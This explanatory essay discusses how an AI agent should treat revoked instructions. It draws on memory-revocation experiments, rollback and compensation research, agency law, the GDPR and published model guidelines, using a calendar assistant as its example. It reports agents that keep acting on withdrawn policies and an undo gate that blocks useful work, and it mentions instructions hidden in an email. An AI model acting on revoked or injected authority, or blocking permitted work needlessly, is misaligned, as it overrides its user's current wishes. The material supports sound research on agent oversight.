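A system must also remove what an agent concluded from a revoked record but keep conclusions that have other support. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, tested this with two small models and real, anonymised hospital records. The agent listed a patient's drugs from a file that included another patient's pharmacy document. The hospital then revoked the document as misfiled, and the agent made a new list. In some cases, a valid document also named a drug from the revoked one, so that drug still belonged on the list.

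This kind of revocation is closer to annulment than to repeal, because the document never belonged in the file. In 288 uses after the revocation, no model listed a drug that depended on the misfiled document alone. In the main test on new patients, the models kept the independently supported drug in 18 or 19 of 20 cases, whether they used stored memory or read the documents again.

Every method in the test had already removed the revoked document, or the conclusions drawn from it, before the agent made its new list. Chu ran no positive control under revocation, which would have deliberately left the old conclusions in memory to see whether the models repeated them. The zero therefore confirms that the removal software worked, but it doesn't show how the models would behave if the software missed something.

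A related experiment did include such a version. The strength of one prescription in the file changed, and the system left the old conclusions in place. Both models then listed the old strength for 8 of 13 patients and the new one for none. They listed the new strength for 8 or 9 patients when the system repaired or rebuilt the memory, and for all 13 when they reread the current documents. Whenever a model left out the new strength after a repair or rebuild, the correct value was in its memory.

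Rereading the documents also used fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) when records were short. In the main test, memory with targeted repairs used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many. With records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but rereading only the relevant documents used fewer still. After a revocation, an agent with a short file should probably reread the sources rather than rely on its old conclusions.

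### How often do deployed agents fail in this way?

None of these studies measures how often agents act on revoked instructions in real use. The researchers wrote the policies, planted the outdated memories and chose when to revoke them. Nakayashiki says the experiments don't show how often such constraints become outdated in real use. A 43% failure rate in a memory store that always contains a revoked policy is a poor guide to the rate in a store that rarely contains one. Most of the policy tests also had agents choose an action from a list but not carry it out.

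Deployed agents could do better than these tests suggest, because a company may check permissions outside the model or ask a person to approve risky actions. They could also do worse, because their memory may contain thousands of records and many notes by other agents.

Better models will probably fix only some of the failures. The stronger models Zhu tested almost never followed a withdrawn request within a conversation. But a model can't act on a revocation if the memory system hides it, or tell World A from World B if the record of grants is missing. Companies can look for these faults by withdrawing a harmless instruction and checking, days later, whether any agent that shares the memory still follows it.

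## Should an AI undo what it did under a revoked instruction?

Suppose Dana told an AI assistant to decline all meetings in June and now says, "Forget what I said about June." Dana may want the refusals taken back (annulment), may only want the assistant to send no more of them (repeal), or may want it to hold off for a day while Dana checks something (suspension), and has probably not thought about which. The assistant should stop declining meetings in all three cases, but what it should do about the earlier refusals depends on which one Dana meant.

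By then the assistant has dealt with six invitations:

- Two organisers have rebooked. One moved the meeting to July, and the other gave Dana's place to another trader.
- One refusal is still a draft.
- One meeting falls in a week when Dana will be on holiday anyway.
- The organisers of the last two meetings have received the refusals but have not yet done anything about them.

The assistant needs a default for when Dana's words don't settle the matter. It could do nothing more, try to restore the earlier situation, or infer from Dana's reason for revoking the instruction which kind of removal fits.

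### Stop only

Under this default, the assistant sends no more refusals, leaves the earlier ones in place and tells Dana what they were. The argument for it is that withdrawing the instruction to decline meetings does not authorise the assistant to write to an organiser and take back a refusal, which is a new action that affects someone else. Mistakes are also fairly easy to correct, because Dana can ask the assistant to take the refusals back a minute later.

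But if Dana doesn't read the assistant's report until the evening, another organiser may have filled the place by then. Stopping can also leave a job half done. If the assistant promised in the refusals that Dana would suggest other dates, the organisers will be waiting for a message that never comes, so the assistant has to mention the promise in its report. Stopping without a report is worse, since Dana may assume that saying "forget it" was enough.

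### Restore

Under the restore default, the assistant tries to make things as they would be if Dana had never given the instruction. Dana has had authority over the calendar all along, and someone who no longer wants meetings declined may well not want the results of having declined them either.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) turned a version of this default into an algorithm for agents whose users change their requirements partway through a task. The algorithm checks the agent's past actions in order for the first one that conflicts with the new requirements and can't be exactly reversed. From that action onwards, it reverses what it can and offsets what it can't, for example by sending a correction after an email. The agent then makes a new plan. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as those from restarting the whole task, and the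 agent wasted about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the best point to go back to is just before that first conflict. However, they only compare different points to go back to, and don't consider undoing some of the later actions while keeping others. If the assistant declined an ordinary meeting and then the holiday meeting, the algorithm would take back both refusals, although Dana can't attend the holiday meeting. The search also skips actions that can be exactly reversed, so a draft refusal written before any refusal went out could stay in the folder unless the new plan dealt with it.

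The tests also left out the hardest part of Dana's case, which is working out whether the user wants the results undone. Each revision in the tests directly contradicted something the agent had done, so the agent did not have to make that judgement. But someone can want an instruction to end and still be content with its results. Dana might say "Forget what I said about June, I've spoken to everyone myself", and taking back the refusals would then confuse five organisers for no benefit.

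Restoring what was removed can also damage other people's arrangements. In *“Canceled” Doesn’t Mean It Didn’t Happen*, a post on a software company's blog, Bartak (2026) warns that a restore can erase someone else's later work unless the program checks for changes as it writes. If the assistant could edit the organiser's schedule directly, putting Dana back might remove the trader who now has the place.

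### Infer from the reason

Under the third default, the assistant treats a mistaken or unauthorised instruction as annulled and tries to take back the refusals. If Dana has changed their mind, it treats the instruction as repealed and lets the refusals stand. "Hold on" suspends the instruction, so the assistant sends nothing but keeps a record of what Dana wanted. If the reason is unclear and enough is at stake, it asks.

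Legal systems usually match reasons to effects this way, but the match works less well for an assistant. Suppose Dana says "I finished the accounts early, so I'm free in June after all". This is a change of mind, and nothing was wrong with the instruction when Dana gave it. But if the assistant treats it as a repeal and leaves its refusals in place, Dana will miss two meetings that are still open, which Dana almost certainly doesn't want. The March rentals are over when a town repeals its licence rule in April, but Dana revokes the instruction in May, before the June meetings, so the main effect of the refusals is still to come.

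The reason therefore works better as evidence of what Dana wants now. It is most useful when the instruction never came from Dana, for example because a colleague gave it without permission or someone hid it in an email the assistant read. In that case Dana never chose any of the refusals, and the assistant should presume that they have to be undone.

A rough calculation shows when asking Dana is worth the interruption. Let *p* be the probability that Dana wants a meeting back, *L* the harm of wrongly leaving it declined, *R* the harm of wrongly accepting it again, and *q* the harm of interrupting Dana to ask. If the assistant doesn't ask, the lowest expected harm it can achieve is min(*pL*, (1 − *p*)*R*). If Dana will answer promptly, the assistant should ask whenever *q* is lower than that.

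Suppose *p* is 70%, missing a wanted meeting would cost Dana 100 euros, and an unwanted acceptance would cost 40. Leaving the refusal in place then costs 70 euros on average and accepting again costs 12, so a question is worth asking if it takes less than 12 euros' worth of Dana's attention. For coffee with a neighbour, the limit might be a few cents, and the assistant should choose without asking. An assistant can only guess at these numbers. One question can cover several meetings, which reduces the attention needed for each.

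### When a human agent's authority ends

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the US rules for withdrawing authority from human agents. A principal can revoke an agent's authority, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Earlier acts still bind the principal. If Dana lets a friend order stock and revokes that authority on Tuesday, Dana still has to pay for an order the friend placed on Monday. Dana may even have to pay for an order placed on Wednesday, if Dana had led the supplier to believe that the friend could buy on Dana's behalf and nobody had told the supplier otherwise.

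Revocation therefore works like a repeal, which supports the stop-only default. The friend has no duty to ring the supplier on Tuesday and try to cancel the order, and may have no authority to do so.

Ratification is the opposite of annulment because it supplies authority retroactively. If the friend orders without authority and Dana later approves, the law treats the order as authorised from the start. In the English case *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), a man made an offer to a company, and someone without authority accepted it on the company's behalf. The man withdrew the offer before the company ratified the acceptance. The Court of Appeal still held him to the contract because the ratification took effect from the time of the acceptance. Under the American *Restatement*, by contrast, ratification comes too late once the other side has withdrawn.

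The American rule is the better model for the assistant. An organiser who rebooked had no reason to doubt the refusal, and a backdated decision by Dana should not upset arrangements the organiser has made since. Ratification is also useful if the instruction came from someone without permission to give it. Dana can adopt the refusal for the holiday week and reject the other refusals.

The comparison with agency law partly fails because an agent whose authority has ended should not act for the principal at all, while Dana's assistant has lost only one instruction and still runs the calendar. It may already have general permission to accept invitations. Stopping without undoing anything therefore fits best when Dana has dismissed the assistant, or when only the June instruction allowed it to write to organisers.

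Agency law also deals mainly with who is bound to outsiders. It can establish that an organiser may rely on a refusal, but not whether Dana would like the assistant to ask for the place back.

The rule about notice suits people better than software, because it protects a human agent who acts in good faith before hearing of the revocation. An AI system doesn't need that protection, and a scheduled job or a second agent may continue for hours after the message reaches the conversation. Between Dana and the company that runs the assistant, it would be fairer to count the revocation from when Dana sent it, because the company controls how quickly the message spreads through its system.

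### Withdrawing consent to the use of data

European data protection law has a similar rule for consent. Under Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can withdraw their consent to the use of their personal data at any time, but this does not make earlier use unlawful. If a shop emailed offers to Dana in May with her consent, those emails remain lawful even if she withdraws it in June.

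So far this is a repeal. But Article 17 adds a right to have the data erased if its use depended on the consent and has no other legal ground. The shop must take Dana's address off its marketing list, though it can keep an invoice that tax law requires it to store. The tax rule is a separate reason to keep the invoice, just as the holiday is a separate reason to decline one of the meetings.

The GDPR thus separates whether an earlier act was lawful from whether its results may remain. Likewise, the assistant did nothing wrong when it declined the meetings, but that doesn't justify stop only, which would leave Dana with the refusals.

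The duty to clean up in data protection doesn't automatically carry over to meetings. Erasing an address takes the shop little effort and mostly affects Dana, whereas taking back a refusal also requires effort from an organiser. The GDPR also protects people from companies that may want to keep their data, while an assistant should have no interest of its own in whether a refusal stands. Article 19 is a more useful model for dealing with outsiders. It requires the shop to tell anyone who received the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

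### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Under it, an instruction does not apply if it conflicts with one from a higher authority, if the model suspects it is mistaken, or if a later message at the same level "contradicts it, overrides it, or otherwise makes it irrelevant". If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant.

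These grounds are close to the reasons in the infer default: lack of authority, mistake and change of mind. But whichever ground applies, the model should typically ignore the instruction. As when a program deletes a rule from a rule set, this settles what applies next but not what to do about earlier results. OpenAI also told models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. That applies both to the refusals and to the messages taking them back.

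OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compares it in detail with the earlier text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. The company also added a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

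Controlling side effects used to be a "root" principle, which no user could override, but is now a "user" principle, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it made no practical difference according to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted. For revoked instructions, the new level seems right when the effects fall on Dana, who can tell the assistant to put everything back without asking. It is less suitable for effects on the organisers, who have no say in Dana's settings.

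The new version also warns models against substituting their own judgement for the user's. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model can point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but its guess about a later choice does not count as "a decision the user has already made". This counts against restoring everything merely on the grounds that Dana will probably want it. It does not rule out inferring a reason, since interpreting what Dana has already said is different from predicting a later decision.

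Mowshowitz also describes guidance that a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings where it can and ask for clarification where necessary. For the two open meetings, the model could cover both readings by asking the organisers to keep Dana's place until the evening, but that would be another message Dana has not approved.

OpenAI's more general statements can support either side. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgement where instructions don't explicitly address a situation, combined with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. Under *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Taking back the five refusals could count as filling in a detail that Dana left out or as causing five new side effects.

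Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on character than on rules of this kind. Anthropic wants its model Claude to have good values and be very good at its job, as a person can. The document holds unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones, and asks for special care before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Taking back refusals unasked would have to meet that higher standard, which favours stopping only. But a good human assistant would hardly leave five refusals standing without mentioning them.

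None of these principles settles whether revoking an instruction also means undoing its results. Developers could add a short rule that when a user revokes an instruction, the AI should stop and list what it did under that instruction. It should also ask before contacting anyone else, unless the user has already made clear whether it should. Written guidance alone would not be enough, since OpenAI acknowledges, according to Newsroom America, that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

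### The six meetings

The assistant first has to know which refusals came from the June instruction. If the calendar shows only "declined", the assistant can't tell its own refusals from one Dana sent personally. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, argues that an agent's outside commitments must stay traceable to the record that authorised them. It finds that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving such records than on governing or recovering them.

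The table applies each default strictly, with separate columns for the three reasons the assistant might infer.

| Meeting | Stop only | Restore | Infer: mistaken or unauthorised | Infer: change of mind | Infer: "hold on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to July | Leave it | Ask to move it back | Explain, and ask about joining in July | Leave it | Leave it for now |
| Place given away | Leave it | Ask for the place back | Explain, and ask if another place is free | Leave it | Leave it for now |
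| Refusal still a draft | Don't send it | Delete it | Delete it | Delete it | Keep it unsent |
| During the holiday | Leave it | Accept again, unless the assistant checks for other reasons to decline | Leave it | Leave it | Leave it |
| Two still open | Leave them | Accept again | Accept again | Leave them | Leave them for now |
| New June invitations | Show them to Dana | Show them to Dana | Show them to Dana | Show them to Dana | Keep them until Dana decides |

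The AI should not send the draft, since no organiser has seen it and sending it would be a new act under a revoked instruction. Dana can't attend the holiday meeting whatever happens to the June instruction, so that refusal should stand. If it gave a false reason, such as that Dana was taking no meetings in June, Dana may want to correct that.

The assistant should not try to reverse either rebooking. Both organisers acted on a refusal from Dana's side, much like someone who has spent a grant that an office awarded by mistake. If the instruction was a mistake, it is reasonable to apologise and ask about joining later, but the organisers should be free to say no. Even then, Dana should approve the message first, because Dana may care how the organisers hear about the mistake.

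Only the two open meetings are difficult, and none of the defaults handles them well when applied strictly. Stop only and a strict repeal could make Dana miss meetings Dana now wants to attend, while restoring could commit Dana to meetings Dana still wants to avoid. The assistant should stop at once and ask Dana the same day whether to tell these two organisers that Dana can come after all. If Dana has already said "I'm free in June after all", and normally lets the assistant accept invitations, it can write to the organisers without asking Dana. It should still ask them whether the place is free, since an organiser may have filled it in the last hour.

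If Dana doesn't answer and an organiser plans to fill the place that night, the assistant has a reason to act alone. Asking the organiser to wait until morning is a small request that leaves both outcomes open, whereas accepting the invitation would make the decision for Dana.

If Dana says "Hold on", the assistant should also ask again before the first reply to a new invitation is due. If Dana never returns to the subject, new invitations will go unanswered, and the organisers may take silence as a refusal. The assistant should not resume declining meetings on its own after a few days, because each refusal would be a new act on an instruction that Dana had put on hold.

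## What can an AI agent do about effects that cannot be undone?

Even if Dana clearly wants the June refusals taken back, the assistant can't unsend them. It can only write again to the organisers, who will then have received two messages about a meeting that needed none. How well an agent can make up for an effect depends largely on what happened before it acted, such as whether it saved the old state and whether it could have delayed a step with serious consequences.

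### Four kinds of action

Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's actions into four classes. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to arrange an evening for customers in a rented hall, then cancels it.

| Class | Meaning | Example | After Dana cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the world | The agent only reads information | Comparing the prices of halls | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Posting "closed on 12 June" on the stall's web page | Delete the notice |
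| Compensable | No exact reversal exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Emailing invitations to 30 customers | Email them again to cancel |
| Irreversible | Nothing makes up for the action, or doing so costs too much | Paying a non-refundable deposit of 200 euros | The money is gone |

The paper uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, which is confusing because the word normally means that repeating an action has no further effect. Posting a notice is idempotent in the normal sense if posting it again changes nothing, but the first posting still changes the web page.

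The classes come from database theory. A long database transaction can delay shorter ones because it holds the data it needs. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of smaller ones, so that other work can run in between. If the series stops partway, the database runs compensating transactions to "amend a partial execution". For example, a travel program that has booked a hotel but can't get a flight would cancel the hotel booking.

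"Amend" is the right word because someone may have used the result of one step before the next step failed. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, warns that compensation doesn't necessarily return the data to its starting state. Compensation also has to suit the particular application, just as a court's award of money has to suit the goods a buyer can't return.

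### Going back to the first conflict

Zhai and colleagues propose a method that finds the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, and undoes or offsets what it can from that action onwards. The method also cuts the agent's working context back to just before the conflict, and the agent then makes a new plan.

Suppose the assistant compared halls, posted the notice, sent the invitations, ordered paper bags that the stall needs anyway, and paid the deposit, in that order. When Dana cancels the evening, the invitations are the first conflict the method finds. The assistant emails the customers and cancels the bags, but can do nothing about the deposit.

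As printed, the algorithm works forwards from the conflict, whereas agent systems based on sagas usually work backwards. According to *Janus* (2026), which compares several of these systems, one called Atomix compensates in reverse order of dependency. Working backwards is safer when a later action relies on an earlier one. For example, if the assistant had paid for a caterer to come to the hall, it should cancel the caterer while the hall booking still exists, because the caterer may ask for the booking number.

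### What StreamBench found

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on StreamBench, a benchmark they built with three tasks, which were planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Each task took 12 to 15 steps. The change of instructions came right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action. The 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 covered seven policies, five of which are in the main comparison. A second copy of the model scored each result from 1 to 5.

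The right-hand column covers only the runs in which the user cancelled a requirement. These are the closest to revoking an instruction.

| Policy | Average quality | Average steps wasted | Quality after a cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 4.94 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.46 |
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 2.94 |
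| Continue with the new instructions, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 2.80 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 2.06 |

Overall, the proposed method scored about the same as restarting. After a cancellation, however, restarting scored half a point higher, and the proposed method scored only slightly higher than carrying on without undoing anything. This ranking is uncertain because each cancellation score comes from only a fraction of the 144 runs per policy, but it gives little support for using the method when a user revokes an instruction.

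The paper describes cancellation as the easiest change for every policy, because the agent only has to send a follow-up notice. Its scores support this only for restarting and for the agent that knew about the change from the start. That agent scored 4.94, about a point and a half more than the best policy that had to repair things afterwards, so not having acted yet helped more than any method of repair.

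The low figure for wasted steps is largely due to the timing. The change came right after the conflicting action, so a rollback had almost no later work to discard. The researchers also tested later changes in a separate simulation, using a scripted stand-in for the model. When the change came after every compensable and irreversible action, the method wasted 2.1 steps, compared with 7.7 for restarting. In that case, quality was nearly the same for every policy.

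The tools were simulated, so no emails reached real customers, and the scores depend on how a model rated the outcomes. The benefit also varied between models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, going back to the first conflict scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the user's change (2.08).

### How much does the theorem prove?

There is a short proof that the best point to go back to is just before the first conflict. If the agent goes back less far, the conflict remains. If it goes back further, it has at least as much to compensate for and at least as much work to throw away. (The proof says the costs are strictly higher, but its assumptions allow them to be equal, so there may be other points that are just as good.)

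The proof assumes that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the new instructions. Dana's web page is a counterexample. Its notice that the stall is closed on 12 June is reversible, so the search skips it, and it came before the invitations, so the rollback doesn't reach it. Unless the assistant notices the problem when it replans, customers will stay away on a day when the stall is open. Zhai and colleagues call the assumption a reasonable approximation, which is true for private drafts, but a reversible action that other people can see should count as a conflict until someone reverses it.

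The theorem doesn't protect unrelated later work either, such as the refusal for Dana's holiday week. The assistant ordered the paper bags after sending the invitations, so it cancels the bag order, perhaps for a fee, and then has to place it again.

The paper's broader claim, that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility", follows almost directly from the definitions of the four classes. It is still a helpful reminder that recovering a deposit depends on the hall's cancellation policy, not on how clever the model is. A related result is less sound because it estimates how many compensable or irreversible actions an agent will take from the share of its tools in those classes. An agent may have many such tools and rarely use them.

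### Undoing only what depended on the instruction

An agent can instead trace what came from the revoked instruction and leave everything else alone, much as Governatori and Rotolo's logic does when a court annuls a rule. In computing, the idea goes back to the truth-maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each belief so that a program could withdraw the belief when a reason failed (*DeepRewind*, 2026).

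| Action | Go back to the first conflict | Undo only what depended on the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on the web page | Stays up, unless the new plan covers it | Delete it |
| Invitations | Email customers to cancel | Email customers to cancel |
| Paper bags | Cancel the order | Keep the order |
| Deposit | Lost | Lost |

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on agents that had acted on a bad memory. The agent's software records which memories, claims and tool results each step used. Once someone has identified the bad memory, the software follows these links to find everything that might depend on it. A step doesn't count as affected just because it came later. The software then keeps whatever has independent support and reruns only the steps needed for a correct answer.

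The program answered correctly in 85.3% of 150 constructed cases. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what needed repair, was correct in 77.3% and used many more model calls. But when the researchers repeated the user's last request with the repaired memory, the error came back in 26.6% of the cases that the program's narrow repair had fixed, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. For outdated memories that should already have been deleted or updated, which most resemble a revoked instruction, the error came back in 78.1%.

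Rerunning nearly all the steps reduced the overall rate to 7.1%, but it took 24 model calls per case instead of about six. An agent could reasonably recompute its own notes and conclusions freely, since this uses only computing time and bothers nobody. It should cancel an order only when the order depended on the revoked instruction, because cancelling inconveniences the supplier.

The check for independent support is also lenient, since one sound source is enough to keep a whole step. If a plan set both a destination and a budget, the program would keep it even if the sound source supported only the destination. And the method repairs only the agent's own records. It can trace the invitations to the cancelled evening, but someone still has to write to the customers.

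### How many tools have an undo?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that AI agents can use into five classes, including one added for effects that are hard to recover from. The tools come from 20 servers built on a common standard for connecting models to software.

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| Restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
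| Hard to recover: needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

By this count, more than half of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible. The count doesn't measure how often agents use each tool, and the labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with the help of AI. One of the two researchers then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft labels. The reviewer agreed with the label "restorable" for one of the 31 tools that had it, and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. The shares are therefore unreliable, but exact restoration is probably even rarer than the table suggests.

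Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing a change. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The notice on Dana's web page meets the last condition only until a customer reads it.

They also class a message to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it, while Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable. Either can be right, depending on the message. A prompt correction may repair nearly all the harm if the assistant declines a meeting by mistake, but it repairs none if the assistant sends Dana's customer list to a competitor. A single class for the "send email" tool can't fit both cases, so an agent needs to consider who will receive the message and what they could do with it.

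### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

Saving a copy of a file before an agent edits it may not be enough to undo the edit safely if someone else changes the file before the agent restores it. Waghmare and Sufi compared three approaches to this situation: restoring the whole saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had touched the file since, and merging, which removes the agent's edit from the current version. Each approach gave the same result on all four test files.

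| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Leaves the file for a person to sort out |

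Other tools had similar problems. In Git, which keeps a history of changes to software, an agent saved a change and a colleague then saved another. The usual undo command removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added.

The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that checked only for the original state would have counted the result as a success. These experiments show that a test of an undo has to check both that the agent's effect is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there. The experiments were small and staged, with people editing one after another, and they don't show how often such work is lost.

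### What has to happen beforehand

Researchers have done little work on undoing what agents do. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, whereas 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only correct an agent's own memory or back out of a half-finished task, so even fewer deal with effects on the outside world, such as a payment. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeds after stored information has gone wrong, or what resources it takes. The survey doesn't cover every work in the field, but Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so the low count is stronger evidence that such work is rare.

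Saving the old state is the simplest preparation. The software should confirm that the save succeeded before the agent changes anything, and treat the action as harder to undo if the save failed. But saving the agent's own state is not enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model analyse 95 failed agent runs, and judged that restoring an earlier state of the agent would have been sufficient in 35. In another 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also warn that a restored agent may repeat actions it no longer remembers, including payments.

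A log can prevent that if it is kept outside the part of the agent's memory that a rollback erases. For each action, the log should record the instruction behind it, what the agent did, and how to cancel or offset the action. Without the instruction, the assistant can't tell that the paper bags had nothing to do with the evening. Developers should also write the cancelling step when they add a tool. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for leaving a language model to find the right cancelling operation and its inputs, because the model may make them up. Microsoft adds that each compensating step should be safe to repeat, in case the compensation fails partway.

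Leaving irreversible steps until last probably helps most, given how well the agent that knew about the change from the start did on StreamBench. *Atomix* (2026) separates running a tool from making its effects final, and holds back irreversible effects until that second step. In *Cordon* (2026), messages and other outside effects wait in a queue until the system has checked them against what the user currently wants. If the assistant had held the invitations until the evening and paid the deposit on the last day the hall allowed, Dana could have cancelled in the afternoon at no cost. Waiting also has drawbacks, since another customer may take the hall and the assistant can't plan around replies to invitations it hasn't sent.

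Forbidding irreversible steps altogether prevents more useful work. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. The gate rates the undo from 0 to 1 and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8, even if its effects could be partly compensated. They tested it with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type, with the largest gains for weaker models on airline tasks. One of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. The scores measure only task completion, so the gate may have prevented some harm that they don't reflect. But many useful actions are irreversible, and for those it makes more sense to ask the user first than to refuse.

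After a revocation, the assistant should tell Dana what remains: 30 customers have received an invitation and a cancellation, some may have seen the notice about 12 June, and the hall will not refund the 200-euro deposit. It should not report that it has "undone" the evening. Dana can then decide whether to phone a few customers or ask the hall to move the deposit to another date. Telling Dana about the no-refund rule would have been more useful before the assistant paid the deposit, because Dana might have decided to wait.
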